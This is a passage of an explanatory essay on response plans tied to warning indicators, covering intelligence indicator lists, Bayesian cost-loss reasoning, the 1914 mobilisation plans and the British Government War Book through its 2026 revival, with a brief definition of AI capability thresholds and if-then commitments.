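# Response plans tied to warning indicators: nuclear and security crises, and dangerous AI capabilities

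## How a response plan tied to warning indicators works

A response plan tied to warning indicators lists signs that a particular danger may be approaching and states in advance what officials will do if each one appears. General staffs have used such plans for mobilisation, and nuclear-armed states have used them for alerts. Operators of nuclear power plants use them to decide when people living nearby should evacuate. Since 2023, AI developers have published similar plans called if-then commitments, in which they promise to take a stated measure if an AI model reaches a stated level of ability.

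The parts of a response plan are easiest to see in a case that involves no deception, such as flooding in a small riverside town with a water gauge upstream. The level at the gauge is the *indicator*, an observable sign, named in advance, that a danger may be approaching. Four metres is the *trigger*, the state of the indicator at which the town must act or decide. The *response* is to move everyone who lives by the water to the school on the hill. The duty engineer has the *activation authority*, which means she is the person entitled to declare that the river has reached four metres and to start the evacuation. The *stand-down rule* is that everyone goes home once the level has stayed under three and a half metres for twelve hours. Without that rule, somebody has to volunteer to say that the danger is over and take the blame if the water comes back.

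Driftwood may jam below the gauge and push the reading up to four metres while the town is safe. This is a *false alarm*, in which the river meets the trigger although there is no danger. A *missed warning* is a flood that arrives before anyone has activated the plan. The gauge may have been broken, or the engineer may have read 4.2 metres and decided to wait until morning. A better gauge would fix only the first problem.

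### Four degrees of binding

Plans differ in how firmly the trigger commits the town to act. An *automatic response* follows the trigger with no further decision, as when a rising float switch shuts a floodgate. People can carry out an automatic response too, if their orders leave them nothing to decide. In a *default response*, the evacuation begins thirty minutes after the trigger unless a named person, such as the mayor, stops it. With a *prepared option*, the town has hired the buses and typed the order, but nobody moves until the mayor signs it. Some towns only post the river level on a website, which is an indicator with no response attached.

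A default response and a prepared option can look identical on paper, since both need the same gauge, the same buses and the same mayor. The difference matters when the mayor is asleep, out of reach or still arguing with the council, because an evacuation then goes ahead under the default response but not under the prepared option. Such delays are common in emergencies, yet the wording of a plan often leaves unclear which of the two officials have written. A rule that "will" apply is in practice a prepared option if the person in charge can ignore it without consequences.

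*Pre-delegation* gives a subordinate permission in advance to act under stated conditions. For example, the mayor might tell the engineer to order the evacuation herself if the telephones are down. This lets someone closer to the river make the decision, but it leaves open whether the engineer must then act or only may.

### Where indicators come from

A government that fears attack must first work out what to watch, because a hostile army has no obvious gauge as a river does. Cynthia Grabo, an American intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980, spent most of her career on that problem. She served throughout the life of the Watch Committee, the interagency body that looked for signs of a coming attack between 1950 and 1975. In *Anticipating Surprise*, a shortened version of a classified textbook she had written thirty years earlier, Grabo (2002) dated the first American indicator lists to about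 1948, when the intelligence agencies began to write down what the Soviet Union might do before it started a war.

The lists are based on the idea that a country must do certain things before it can go to war. It has to supply its forces, move or at least alert them, and order the attack. The compilers turned these general steps into signs that an agent or a camera could detect, drawing on logic and long precedent, the adversary's military doctrine, and its conduct in recent wars and crises. Evidence of recent conduct was the scarcest of these sources and among the most useful. American analysts refined their lists using what they had learned about mobilisation and supply from Soviet preparations for the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia. Grabo also insisted on distinguishing indicators from indications, which outsiders tend to confuse. An indicator is a step that the adversary may take, and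 is listed even in quiet times, while an *indication* is information that the adversary is actually taking it.

*A Study in Indications Methodology*, a once-secret paper by Ramsey and Boerner from the early 1960s, describes the list of warning indicators that the National Indications Center then used. The list held 123 actions: 28 concerned forces that could strike another continent, 62 concerned general military activity, and 33 concerned civilian life. The actions included the forward movement of tankers and long-range bombers, restrictions on leave, the appearance of new cipher systems, the building of shelters, and the recall of Soviet scientists from visits abroad. The list also included both more belligerent propaganda and a sudden turn to softer propaganda, which might be an attempt to lull the United States.

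Ramsey and Boerner tested whether such indicators could be used to tell one danger from another. They asked five people with experience of warning to score 28 of the indicators against seven explanations, ranging from a premeditated surprise attack to a diplomatic crisis with no military intent. A score of +2 meant that the indicator was strong evidence for the explanation, and −2 that it was strong evidence against it. The five agreed closely on many indicators but hardly at all on others, and their written reasons showed that they disagreed partly about what the explanations meant. The researchers then averaged the scores for eight indicators. Surprise attack, pre-emptive attack and escalation from a limited war each had a distinct profile, but limited war and guerrilla war looked nearly the same.

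These scores are the opinions of five people, not results from a test against real wars, but the idea behind them is sound. An indicator is useful if it appears more often before the danger than before harmless events that resemble the danger. If armies cancel leave before every large exercise, cancelled leave is weak evidence that war is coming.

Grabo had worked with indicator lists for a long time, but her hopes for them were modest. She noted that even a large mobilisation may involve only a small fraction of the actions on a full list, and that intelligence services will see even fewer of them. In her view, ticking off items "has never produced warning, and it never will". She suspected that the main benefit of a list was what analysts learned while drawing it up. This is a problem for anyone who wants to tie a response to a list, because a trigger is a rule that certain ticked items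 are enough to act on.

### Why warning often fails at the response

A useful response to an enemy's first move takes several steps, and any of them can fail. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) lists four, taken from the strategist Thomas Mahnken: somebody has to observe the move, analysts have to interpret it correctly, leaders have to decide to act on that interpretation, and the action they choose has to be the right one. After a disaster, the natural reform is to improve the first two steps with more sensors and better-organised analysts.

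Richard Betts, an American political scientist, argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that major failures of attack warning come mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and much less from analysts overlooking data. He concluded that no reorganisation of the intelligence agencies could prevent such failures. His later book *Surprise Attack* made the same argument using Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli conflicts.

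Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, General Walter Short, who commanded the army in Hawaii, had a warning and a set of prepared responses but no rule linking them. More intelligence might also have helped him. As Copple recounts, the US Navy issued a war warning on 27 November 1941, ten days before the Japanese raid. Short chose the lowest of three prepared alerts, which was directed against sabotage. His men therefore parked their aircraft close together, which made them easier to guard but also easier for Japanese pilots to hit. On the morning of the raid, army radar on Oahu picked up the approaching aircraft about an hour before the attack, but the duty officer took them for American bombers and told the operators to disregard them.

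Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 comes closer to a controlled comparison. American and British intelligence warned of the attack three months beforehand, and everybody could see the Russian build-up. Yet according to Copple, the attack caught Germany and France off guard because they did not believe that Vladimir Putin was serious.

In *Warning Intelligence*, a 1987 monograph, Grabo agreed that collection is seldom the main culprit and that a warning is useless until it convinces the person who has to act. But she put much of the blame on faulty analysis and rejected the view that failure is inevitable. In nearly every case that mattered, she wrote, people had ignored, misread or badly presented significant signs, and people can learn to do better. Her Pearl Harbor example shows that the two positions are closer than they look. She believed that using all the available reconnaissance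 aircraft to search for the Japanese fleet would have averted the disaster. That search would have been a form of collection, but also a response that somebody had to order based on an uncertain warning.

Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS, 2024) raises a different objection. It argues that psychological bias cannot explain why every twentieth-century decision to go ahead with a strategic surprise attack at the start of a war ended in successful surprise, because bias varies from leader to leader and the result never did. Some of this pattern may come from how cases are counted. An attacker who sees that the victim is alert can cancel, so no failed surprise enters the record and the analysts who gave the warning appear to have been wrong. Betts noted this paradox, quoting the historian Avi Shlaim. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues for grading warnings on a spectrum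 from full success to complete failure instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict, which would at least let a warning count as right about the attack and wrong about the date.

If Betts is even half right, a government gains more by settling its response in advance than by adding another sensor. But a sceptical leader who would have dismissed the estimate can also deny that the trigger has occurred, especially if the trigger is vague. Copple sat in on a planning session where American officers spent more than ninety minutes trying to define "unambiguous warning" for a military plan and ended further apart than they had begun. A plan that waits for unambiguous warning has no trigger, because officials would still have to argue during the crisis about what counts as unambiguous.

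### The case for binding oneself

Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found the theory of nuclear bargaining, wrote in his foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's history of Pearl Harbor that people fail to rise to the occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion ..." (quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). A trigger replaces the question of whether they are sure with a smaller one, such as whether a river has reached four metres. An engineer can answer that even at three in the morning, and her hopes about the weather have little effect on her answer.

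Deciding in advance also saves time. Ramsey and Boerner estimated that mechanical detection of a nuclear attack already under way would give American forces a few hours at most, and probably much less. A government that spends those hours working out who is in charge has no time left to act on the warning. Agreement is also easier to reach beforehand, when nobody in the town knows which street will flood first and the council has time to argue about buses. Once the water is rising, each household knows what it will lose under the plan, as does each ministry or ally in a larger crisis.

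When the danger comes from an opponent, committing to a response in advance may prevent the trigger from ever occurring. This was a central idea of Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose a state threatens to fight if its neighbour crosses a line, but fighting would be ruinous for both. The neighbour crosses anyway, because it expects the threatening state to give way rather than fight. If the threatening state removes its own option to give way, for instance by burning the bridge behind its army, the neighbour has to believe the threat and does not cross. The threatening state thus gains by having fewer options. This works only if the neighbour knows about the commitment, so a plan meant to deter cannot be secret.

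Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott generalised the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), a paper on economic policy. They called it *time inconsistency*, meaning that the best plan today may no longer be the best choice when the time comes to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected has happened. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for dams or levees there. People expect that once their houses are standing, the government will find it better to protect them than to let them flood. They build, and the government pays for the levees. The government ends up with the outcome it set out to avoid, even though its announcement was sincere and its later decision was sensible. A law against building on the plain would have prevented this.

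Kydland and Prescott's argument differs from Schelling's remark about people who wait to be sure, because it does not depend on anyone being weak-willed or deluded. Even a clear-headed government will abandon its plan if keeping it has become the worse option, and others will count on that. Kydland and Prescott proposed making policy rules slow and difficult to change, except in emergencies. That exception is reasonable in monetary policy, but in a response plan it would apply every time the plan was triggered, because the trigger is itself the emergency. A binding plan therefore needs some other protection, such as a short list of people who can stop it or a public penalty for stopping it.

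### The case against

Planners have to imagine the crisis in advance, and they will get parts of it wrong. Grabo observed that every crisis brings developments that nobody had put on a list. Timing is especially hard to predict. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia on 20 and 21 August 1968 had moved to the border on 7 and 8 May and then waited for more than three months. A plan with the trigger "Soviet divisions mobilise at the frontier" would have gone into effect in May, and would have needed either a response that could be sustained until August or a good rule for standing down. In Hungary in 1956, the same army compressed its preparations into a few days. American analysts had once sorted their indicators into long-range, intermediate and short-range signs, but they largely gave this up because experience kept contradicting it.

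An opponent who learns the trigger can also exploit it, by staying just below it or by setting it off repeatedly until the defenders stop reacting, as Egypt did with its yearly exercises before the 1973 war. Defenders can stop reacting even when the opponent isn't trying to cause this. Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe in the first months of the Second World War, often at the last minute, so warnings that were correct when issued appeared false. When the attack came on 10 May 1940, Grabo relates, the French and the Dutch had not alerted their forces. Keeping the trigger secret would protect against manipulation, but deterrence requires that the opponent know it. A government can publish the response and keep the exact trigger vague, but the threat then loses some of the clarity that made it believable.

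Escalation is the most serious worry. Grabo warned that mobilisation may deter an adversary who has not yet decided to attack, or may provoke him to strike first. Schelling had analysed the same mechanism as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, a householder with a gun meets a burglar with a gun. Each would rather the other left quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. If two states each respond automatically to the other's alert, one false alarm on either side is enough to start a sequence that neither government has chosen. A default response lets someone break the sequence, provided they have enough time and accurate information.

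Floods are simpler to plan for than adversaries, because an evacuation does not affect the water level, while an adversary may react to a response. This is a good reason to accept automatic responses more readily for natural hazards and accidents than for adversaries.

### What an alarm is worth

How much a town or government should do in response to one alarm depends partly on how likely the alarm is to be real. When the danger is rare, even a good gauge can give mostly false alarms. Suppose the chance of a dangerous flood on a given night is 1 in 1,000, and a gauge sounds an alarm on 90% of dangerous nights and 2% of harmless ones. Over 100,000 nights, 100 will be dangerous, and the gauge will sound on 90 of them. It will also sound on 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless nights. Of the 2,088 alarms, 90 are real, so the chance that any one alarm means a flood is about 4%.

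The calculation is an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In terms of odds it is very short:

odds after the alarm = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

The odds begin at 1 to 999. Each alarm multiplies them by 0.90 ÷ 0.02, which is 45, so after one alarm they are 45 to 999. If a second, equally accurate gauge also sounds, and its errors are independent of the first's, the odds rise to 2,025 to 999, a chance of about 67%.

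Whether to act depends on what acting costs. Call that cost C, call the loss that it would avert L, and let p be the chance that the danger is real. On average the action saves p × L, so it is worth taking when p × L is greater than C, or in other words when

p > C ÷ L

Weather forecasters call this the cost-loss rule. Sending out a crew with sandbags might cost 10,000 dollars and avert 1 million dollars of damage. The ratio of cost to averted loss is 1%, so the first alarm, at 4%, is more than enough to justify sending the crew. Evacuating the town and closing its factory might cost 4 million dollars and avert losses of 8 million. That ratio is 50%, so the town should wait for the second alarm. The town should take any precaution with a ratio below 0.1% every night, even without an alarm.

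Grabo reached a similar view without the algebra. She thought that a judgment in early December 1941 that an attack on Pearl Harbor was even 10% likely would probably have led commanders to disperse the fleet, and she held that some dangers call for action even at low odds. She was also firm that analysts who always report the worst case destroy their own credibility. Both views fit the rule, because low odds justify a step whose burden is small compared with the disaster, but not every step.

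How much a second alarm adds to the first depends on whether the gauges are independent. Both may send their readings through one faulty relay, or the same jam of driftwood may raise the water at both. Grabo called the equivalent in intelligence work "false confirmation", where reports that seem to come from separate sources turn out to have one origin. The table gives the chance of a real flood in the town under different assumptions. In the rows with partly shared causes, a stated fraction of the first gauge's false alarms have a cause that always sets off the second gauge too. The gauges otherwise behave as before.

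| What the town knows | Chance of a dangerous flood |
|---|---|
| No reading from either gauge | 0.1% |
| One alarm, second gauge not yet read | 4% |
| One alarm, second gauge silent | 0.5% |
| Two alarms, fully independent | 67% |
| Two alarms, 1 in 10 false alarms shared | 26% |
| Two alarms, half of false alarms shared | 7% |
| Two alarms that always sound together | 4% |

A second alarm loses most of its value even if only a small share of false alarms have a cause common to both gauges. If the share is one in ten, two alarms no longer justify the evacuation. A planner who wants a second alarm before a drastic step should therefore care less about the quality of the second gauge than about whether it can fail for the same reason as the first. If the second gauge stays silent, the risk to the town falls most of the way back to its level on an ordinary night, and that silence could serve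 as part of a stand-down rule.

The other inputs are uncertain too. A town can count its past floods, but nobody has a record of nuclear attacks from which to estimate a yearly rate. If the true starting chance is 1 in 10,000, two independent alarms raise the chance of an attack to 17% instead of 67%. An opponent can also raise the false-alarm rate by staging exercises. With the original starting chance and a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 2%, the chance of an attack is about 0.5% after one alarm and about 2% after two.

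Nor does the simple rule allow for a response that causes the harm it is supposed to prevent. Suppose that a false alarm leads a state to mobilise, and that the mobilisation has a chance r of provoking a war as costly as the one it feared. The condition for acting becomes

p > (C ÷ L + r) ÷ (1 + r)

If the cost ratio is 1% and a step carries no risk of provocation, a single alarm that puts the probability at 4% is enough to justify it. If the risk of provocation, r, is 5%, the required probability rises to almost 6%, and the same alarm is no longer enough. Dispersing a fleet and mobilising an army may cost similar amounts but still need different triggers, because mobilising an army looks more like an attack.

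### Frontier models, capability evaluations and capability jumps

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, usually made by one of the few companies that can afford to train it. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Its result can serve as the indicator in an if-then commitment. The trigger is then a *capability threshold*, the level of ability at which stated safeguards or restrictions are due. A capability jump is a rise in ability from one model to the next that is much larger than earlier progress had led people to expect, so a model may cross a threshold before the safeguards are ready.

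## War plans in July 1914 and the British Government War Book

In the last week of July 1914, Germany and Britain put into effect plans they had prepared years before. Germany's plan contained a single response, an attack in the west, which the government set in motion after Russia mobilised. Britain's plan was a long list of precautions that ministers could start before deciding whether to fight.

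### The German deployment plan

Mobilising an army in 1914 meant calling up its reservists, equipping them and carrying them to the frontier by rail. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together, because they had been allies since the 1890s. The German general staff estimated that Russia, with its long distances and sparse railways, would need about six weeks to deploy its full army. It therefore planned to send seven of its eight armies west, beat France within those six weeks and then turn east. Alfred von Schlieffen had developed the idea as chief of the general staff, and his successor, Helmuth von Moltke, revised it. The staff also maintained an alternative plan to deploy most of the army against Russia, until Moltke dropped it in 1913.

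Russian general mobilisation became the trigger because each day that Russia mobilised and Germany did not was a day lost from the six weeks. Mobilisation was easy to detect, since a government cannot call up millions of men in secret, but it was poor evidence of what Russia intended. Russia would have mobilised in much the same way to attack Germany, to defend itself or to frighten Austria-Hungary into leaving Serbia alone.

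Under Germany's war plan, the order to mobilise was also an order to invade Belgium. The German right wing had to pass through the neutral country, and the fortified city of Liège stood across the railways it needed. Moltke wanted the city before the Belgians could prepare its defences, so troops at peacetime strength were to storm it within days of the mobilisation order, while the main armies were still assembling. Germany therefore could not mobilise and then wait behind its frontiers, as Russia and France could. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, seems to have learned about the Liège attack only on 31 July.

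Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July. Tsar Nicholas II approved Russian general mobilisation on the 29th, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from Kaiser Wilhelm II, and approved it again on the afternoon of the 30th. News of the mobilisation reached Berlin around midday on the 31st. Germany declared a "state of imminent danger of war", which started its military precautions, and gave Russia twelve hours to stop all war measures against Germany and Austria-Hungary.

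The ultimatum formally offered Russia a way to stand down, but Nicholas had already told Wilhelm that halting the preparations was technically impossible. He had also promised that his troops would make no provocative move while talks continued. The German ambassador delivered the ultimatum at midnight, and it expired at noon on 1 August. Wilhelm signed the mobilisation order at about five that afternoon, and Germany declared war on Russia the same evening.

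Soon after Kaiser Wilhelm signed the mobilization order, the German ambassador in London telegraphed that Britain might keep France out of the war if Germany did not attack France. Wilhelm was delighted and told Moltke to send the whole army east instead. By his own later account, Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. He said that the existing plan had taken a year of hard work, and that changing it would leave the Kaiser with a disorderly crowd of armed men with nothing to eat. Wilhelm replied that Moltke's uncle, the field marshal who had beaten Austria and France, would have given him a different answer.

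Over Moltke's protests, Wilhelm held back the division that was about to enter Luxembourg, although a small party had already crossed the border and had to be brought back. Late that night King George V telegraphed that there had been a misunderstanding and that Britain had made no such offer. Wilhelm then told Moltke that he could now do as he liked.

General von Staabs, a railway specialist, disputed Moltke's claim that the army could not turn round. In a study published in 1925, he argued that the railways could have put four armies in the east by the middle of August and left three to hold the west. Nobody ever tested his timetable, and he was defending his profession, just as Moltke, writing after his dismissal, was defending his reputation. Even if Staabs was right about the railways, the staff had no current plan for such a move on the evening of 1 August, because Moltke had stopped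 maintaining one the year before. The Kaiser's signature was formally required, but he had only one prepared option to sign.

### Did the timetables cause the war?

The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that plans like this one had taken the decision away from the politicians. In his illustrated history of the First World War (1963), he described the war as "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables", and he developed the case in *War by Time-Table* (1969). On his account, none of the governments wanted a general war. They relied on their armies to deter one another, but each army depended on speed, which left no time for diplomacy when deterrence failed.

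The historian Marc Trachtenberg disputed this in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990). He accepted that German mobilisation meant war, but argued that the key decision-makers knew it. On 29 July, Bethmann had warned the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, that if Russia continued its military measures, Germany would have to mobilise and a European war would then be very hard to prevent. Sazonov and the Tsar knew this when they ordered general mobilisation the next day, because they had concluded that war was coming anyway and did not want to meet it unprepared. Trachtenberg also did not think that the generals had seized control in Berlin. They pressed for military measures on 29 and 30 July, but Bethmann held them off until Russia had acted.

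Jack Levy, a political scientist, gave the plans a larger role than Trachtenberg did and a smaller one than Taylor did. In *Preferences, Constraints, and Choices in July 1914* (1990), he started from what each government wanted. In his reading, German leaders hoped for a war confined to Austria-Hungary and Serbia. They would accept a continental war against France and Russia rather than see Austria-Hungary back down, but they did not want to fight Britain as well. The plans mattered because they removed some of the ways a government could have got what it wanted.

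Trachtenberg is more convincing about 30 July. The German chancellor had just described the trap to the Russians, so it is hard to argue that they stumbled into it. But his case does little to counter the evidence from the evening of 1 August, when the Kaiser wanted a different war from the one in the plan and his chief of staff had no alternative to offer. The timetables did not make Germany fight Russia, but they ensured that a war over Serbia would begin with an invasion of Belgium, which made Britain far more likely to join in.

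July 1914 is also an awkward case for Schelling's argument that a state can gain by giving up its freedom to back down. Germany had done something close to this, and Russia knew the essential part, that German mobilisation would lead to war, but it was not deterred. Leaders who think war is coming regardless have little reason to fear setting it off, and they have a reason to start early.

### How the War Book worked

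Britain's plan came from the Committee of Imperial Defence, a body of ministers, officers and officials that advised the government on defence. Adrian Grant Duff, an army officer on its staff, compiled the first War Book in 1911. *War Books to be rewritten by the end of this year* (Allison, 2026) describes it as a single volume that set out which departments would take which actions, and in which order, as the country passed from peace to war. Clerks kept telegrams drafted and addressed, and printers held proclamations in type, so that nobody would have to write them during the crisis.

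The National Archives' *Cabinet Office*, a catalogue entry for the surviving files, gives the clearest public description of the War Book's layout, though only for later editions. It divides the book into three parts. The first covered the period before any formal declaration and included vital security measures that ministers had to decide on as soon as a threat of war appeared. The second covered the Precautionary Stage, which the government would declare when war seemed likely. The third covered war itself.

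In the middle part, the planners had made the principal measures automatic once the government declared the Precautionary Stage, but left the others to separate Cabinet decisions. The declaration was therefore a prepared option that triggered automatic responses. Busy ministers could start a whole batch of actions with one decision and keep the dangerous choices for themselves.

After the Second World War, the Cabinet's Defence (Transition) Committee required every department of state to maintain its own war book alongside the central one. A single line in the central book might need an entire chapter in the Home Office's or the Ministry of Transport's book. Officials revised the books almost continuously.

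The 1914 edition made the Foreign Secretary responsible for advising the Cabinet that precautions had become necessary, because he was closest to the diplomatic situation. He was to warn the Admiralty and the War Office beforehand so they could prepare. He had to judge for himself when precautions were needed, as no list of Russian or German movements required him to advise the Cabinet. The War Book, though a strong plan for the response, was therefore a weak one for the warning.

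### The War Book in 1914 and 1939

On the morning of 29 July 1914, the Cabinet agreed to institute what was then called the Precautionary Period. According to Hiley's *Spying for the Kaiser*, it did so under pressure from Winston Churchill, who as First Lord of the Admiralty was the minister for the navy. The pressure therefore came from a service minister as well as from the man named in the War Book. The Admiralty telegraphed its squadrons, and after lunch the Prime Minister, Herbert Asquith, walked across Whitehall to send the army's warning. By half past three the last telegram had gone, troops were already returning from leave, and soldiers were taking up posts on bridges and viaducts.

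In his own account, reproduced in History Weblog's *Churchill issues official warning to fleet* (2019), Churchill judged the preparations "thorough and comprehensive". Naval harbours were cleared of other shipping, officials boarded and examined steamers, and the public was astonished. The measures worked very well administratively. Churchill was not a neutral judge, because he had asked for them himself, but Hiley's timings support his assessment.

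Austria-Hungary had then been at war for one day, and Germany's ultimatum to Russia was two days away. The British Cabinet was badly divided over whether to fight, and stayed divided for most of the following week. It could agree on the precautions because guarding a viaduct takes few resources, threatens nobody abroad and is easy to undo. Germany's "state of imminent danger of war" was a similar precautionary stage and did no more harm by itself than Britain's, but the two plans differed in the next step.

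Some British soldiers had wanted a next step more like Germany's. Henry Wilson, the director of military operations, argued in 1911 that Britain must mobilise at exactly the same moment as France, but the government never committed itself to that. France ordered mobilisation on 1 August 1914 and Britain on 4 August, the day it declared war over Belgium. On 5 August the commander of the British force, Sir John French, was still asking whether it should go to Antwerp, and Asquith did not win the Cabinet's agreement to send an army to France until the 6th.

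Britain, like Germany, had only one worked-out military plan, and its timetables were not flexible either. Wilson's staff had prepared detailed railway and shipping schedules for France, but nobody had done the same for Antwerp. But Britain had kept the decision about whether to use the plan separate from the plan itself, and it had a set of useful measures to take in the meantime.

Churchill sent the main fleet north from Portland to its war station on 29 July with Asquith's approval but without consulting the Cabinet. He later wrote that he had avoided raising the matter there in case his colleagues thought it provocative. The British naval move most likely to alarm Germany that week therefore bypassed the reserved procedure.

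The War Book's second great test came in 1939, this time with a law to support it. According to Mason's *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* (2026), an occasional paper from the University of Exeter, Parliament passed the Emergency Powers (Defence) Act on 24 August, ten days before Britain declared war. The Act let ministers make Defence Regulations by Order in Council, which the monarch approves on ministers' advice without a vote in Parliament. By the end of the war they had made 377 of them, on matters ranging from the price of bacon in Northern Ireland to the death penalty for looting. Ministries that had existed only in outline opened within days, including one for economic warfare, and departments followed checklists for rationing and evacuation.

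Mason admires this machinery but also quotes Ronald Wells, a Home Office civil servant who had sat on the War Book sub-committee since 1935, on its weaknesses. The people who wrote the book had always supposed that it could be "operated by people who had no previous dealings with it", but Wells wrote that this proved wrong. Mason adds that ministers also could not manage the measures without knowing how they depended on one another.

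This is a serious problem for any plan of this type, because everything is written down so that the person on duty needs no special knowledge. A checklist is useful for recording who sends a telegram, but less useful for showing how one department's action depends on another's. For example, if the Home Office evacuates a city before the Ministry of Transport has its trains, the evacuees will be stranded at the station overnight.

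### Emergency law for a nuclear war

The 1939 Act expired in 1946. To avoid starting again from nothing, British officials prepared a new Emergency Powers (Defence) Bill in 1948, intending to present it to Parliament at the start of the next emergency, and they kept it under review. Because the bill was already drafted, ministers would only have to find time for a vote.

The National Archives' *Emergency powers 1963* reproduces an official summary of the draft Bill as it stood after the Cuban missile crisis. The Bill went well beyond its predecessors of 1939 and 1940. It would have let ministers require people to do military service, and let the government raise taxes while Parliament was unable to meet. It also provided for "a complete devolution of the powers of Government", including the royal prerogative (the powers that ministers exercise in the monarch's name without an Act of Parliament).

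During a Precautionary Stage, officials called Regional Commissioners would carry out some functions as agents of ministers in London. If a nuclear attack appeared imminent or had happened, each commissioner would take over all necessary powers in his region, subject to any instructions that still came from the centre. The plan pre-delegated authority on a very large scale so that government could continue even if the offices normally in charge had been destroyed.

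The drafters noted that the full effect of the Bill was "not immediately obvious". They also thought it unnecessary to disclose these arrangements before the government had to introduce them. Members of Parliament would therefore have first seen the Bill, and the sweeping transfer of power it contained, in the middle of a crisis, with very little time to read it.

Under the Bill's stand-down rule, the powers would end when an Order in Council declared the emergency over, or six months after both Houses of Parliament had passed resolutions against them. This would have been a real check if the crisis passed. If the bombs fell and Parliament could not meet, the powers would have ended only if the government holding them chose to declare the emergency over.

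Officials rehearsed the War Book's plans every two years during much of the Cold War, according to a Fox News report on the release of the 1970 edition. In the 1968 scenario, Soviet cosmonauts landed on the moon while Warsaw Pact troops massed on the Austrian border. Over the following days, the players learned of invasions of Austria, West Germany, Finland, Turkey, Greece and Italy. The fictional public grew increasingly frightened. People first wrote to the newspapers, then stayed home from work and bought materials for shelters.

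In these exercises, senior civil servants played the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. They received a mock intelligence briefing each day and chose measures in response, such as imposing censorship or sending all but the sickest patients home from hospital. They therefore used the book, which had 16 chapters by then, more as a list of options than as a fixed schedule. David Omand, who played the Prime Minister in one exercise, recalled that the measure to censor private letters "always aroused a lot of debate". Exercises help by revealing such disagreements before a real crisis.

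The people practising were not the people who would decide, which was an obvious weakness. A civil servant who has played the Prime Minister may advise the real one well, but Wells's experience in 1939 suggests that ministers needed the practice themselves. Secrecy made this harder. The government printed only 96 copies of the 1964 edition, so most of the people who would have had to carry out the plan were probably unfamiliar with it.

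A well-prepared plan could also hide a lack of means to carry it out. Waller (2026), in *How Britain Planned For Nuclear War*, writes that officials told Margaret Thatcher in 1983 that the army had 40,000 fewer soldiers than its tasks required. The navy wanted 80 minesweepers to clear the ports and had fewer than 35. Waller, an amateur historian of the period, thinks modest spending made the plans credible again by the end of the decade, shortly before the Soviet threat disappeared, and cites a 1985 exercise in which more than 35,000 troops practised their wartime roles.

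### Why the book lapsed

The Ministry of Defence stopped planning for home defence in about 1990. It closed bunkers and disbanded units, and the exercises ended. The War Book lasted longer, with less and less support. Defence Online (2026) dates its last update to 2004, the year Mason says it was abandoned.

Cost was the main reason. Forces News' *The UK's plan in the event of a war* describes the book as expensive to maintain, and The Week's *Civil defence* says successive prime ministers no longer thought the structures, volunteers and supplies worth the money. With no Soviet Union to plan against, that was reasonable under the cost-loss rule. But keeping a plan on paper costs far less than keeping bunkers and stockpiles, so the same rule does not obviously justify dropping both. The officials who knew how to run the plan retired in the meantime, and their knowledge was the hardest part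 to replace.

Ministers later said that the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 had replaced the War Book. Part II of the Act lets ministers make emergency regulations, but it does not set out what each department should do in a crisis, as the War Book did. Mason notes that ministers cannot use the power to compel military service or ban strikes, and that the offences they create cannot carry more than three months in prison. No government has ever invoked Part II, even during the Covid pandemic. Mason, following the legal scholar Clive Walker, attributes this partly to politicians' reluctance to admit that a crisis may be beyond their control, and partly to their dislike of the Act's checks by Parliament and the courts.

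### The revival of 2026

Sir Richard Knighton, the head of the armed forces, confirmed on 10 April 2026 that Britain was preparing a new War Book. Haynes (2026) reported in *UK working on major plan to prepare country for war* that Knighton wanted to draw on the lessons of the Cold War, adapted to modern society and infrastructure. The government was at first less forthcoming. When a member of Parliament asked that month how the update was going, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis described contingency planning in general terms and did not mention the War Book (Parallel Parliament, *Emergencies*, 2026).

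The policy was official by July. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) lists the "revitalisation" of the War Books under a Home Defence Programme meant to join military and civilian planning. The Cabinet Office coordinates the work while departments update their own plans. In September the armed forces minister, Louise Sandher-Jones, told Parliament that the government had committed to rewriting the books by the end of 2026. The rewriting was still under way in mid-October, according to The National Wales' *Britain readies home defence as Europe revives conscription* (2026).

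A test exercise called Albiston Shadow will follow in 2027. Defence Online describes it as a multi-day rehearsal for hybrid attacks on Britain, which mix methods such as sabotage and hacking, often without open war. Hundreds of officials and ministers will take part. The ministers' involvement would correct the main fault of the 1968 exercise, provided they stay for the difficult parts.

The review will probably expose large gaps in staff, equipment and infrastructure, according to Reader's *Σε πολεμική δίνη η Ευρώπη*, a Greek summary of a Sky News story. Filling those gaps will cost more than writing the books, and setting a deadline for the books does not provide that money.

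The legislation is less advanced than the plan. In 2025 the government accepted a recommendation from its Strategic Defence Review for a Defence Readiness Bill, which would give ministers reserve powers to mobilise industry and reservists before a crisis becomes a war. According to the House of Lords Library (2026), the government first promised the Bill for the beginning of 2026, then for some later session, and left it out of the programme that the King announced in May. Ministers still say they will introduce it during this Parliament. UK Defence Journal's *UK to hold largest home defence exercise in decades* reported that they are also reviewing the 2004 Act and have invited views on it.

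Mason argues that nobody can write a new War Book without also preparing new emergency powers and designing the wartime institutions that would use them. This is a little too strong, because the Cold War editions relied for decades on a Bill that Parliament had never seen, and today's officials could draft another and keep it in reserve. But that Bill would be useful only if Parliament had time to pass it.

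### Would there be time to declare a stage?

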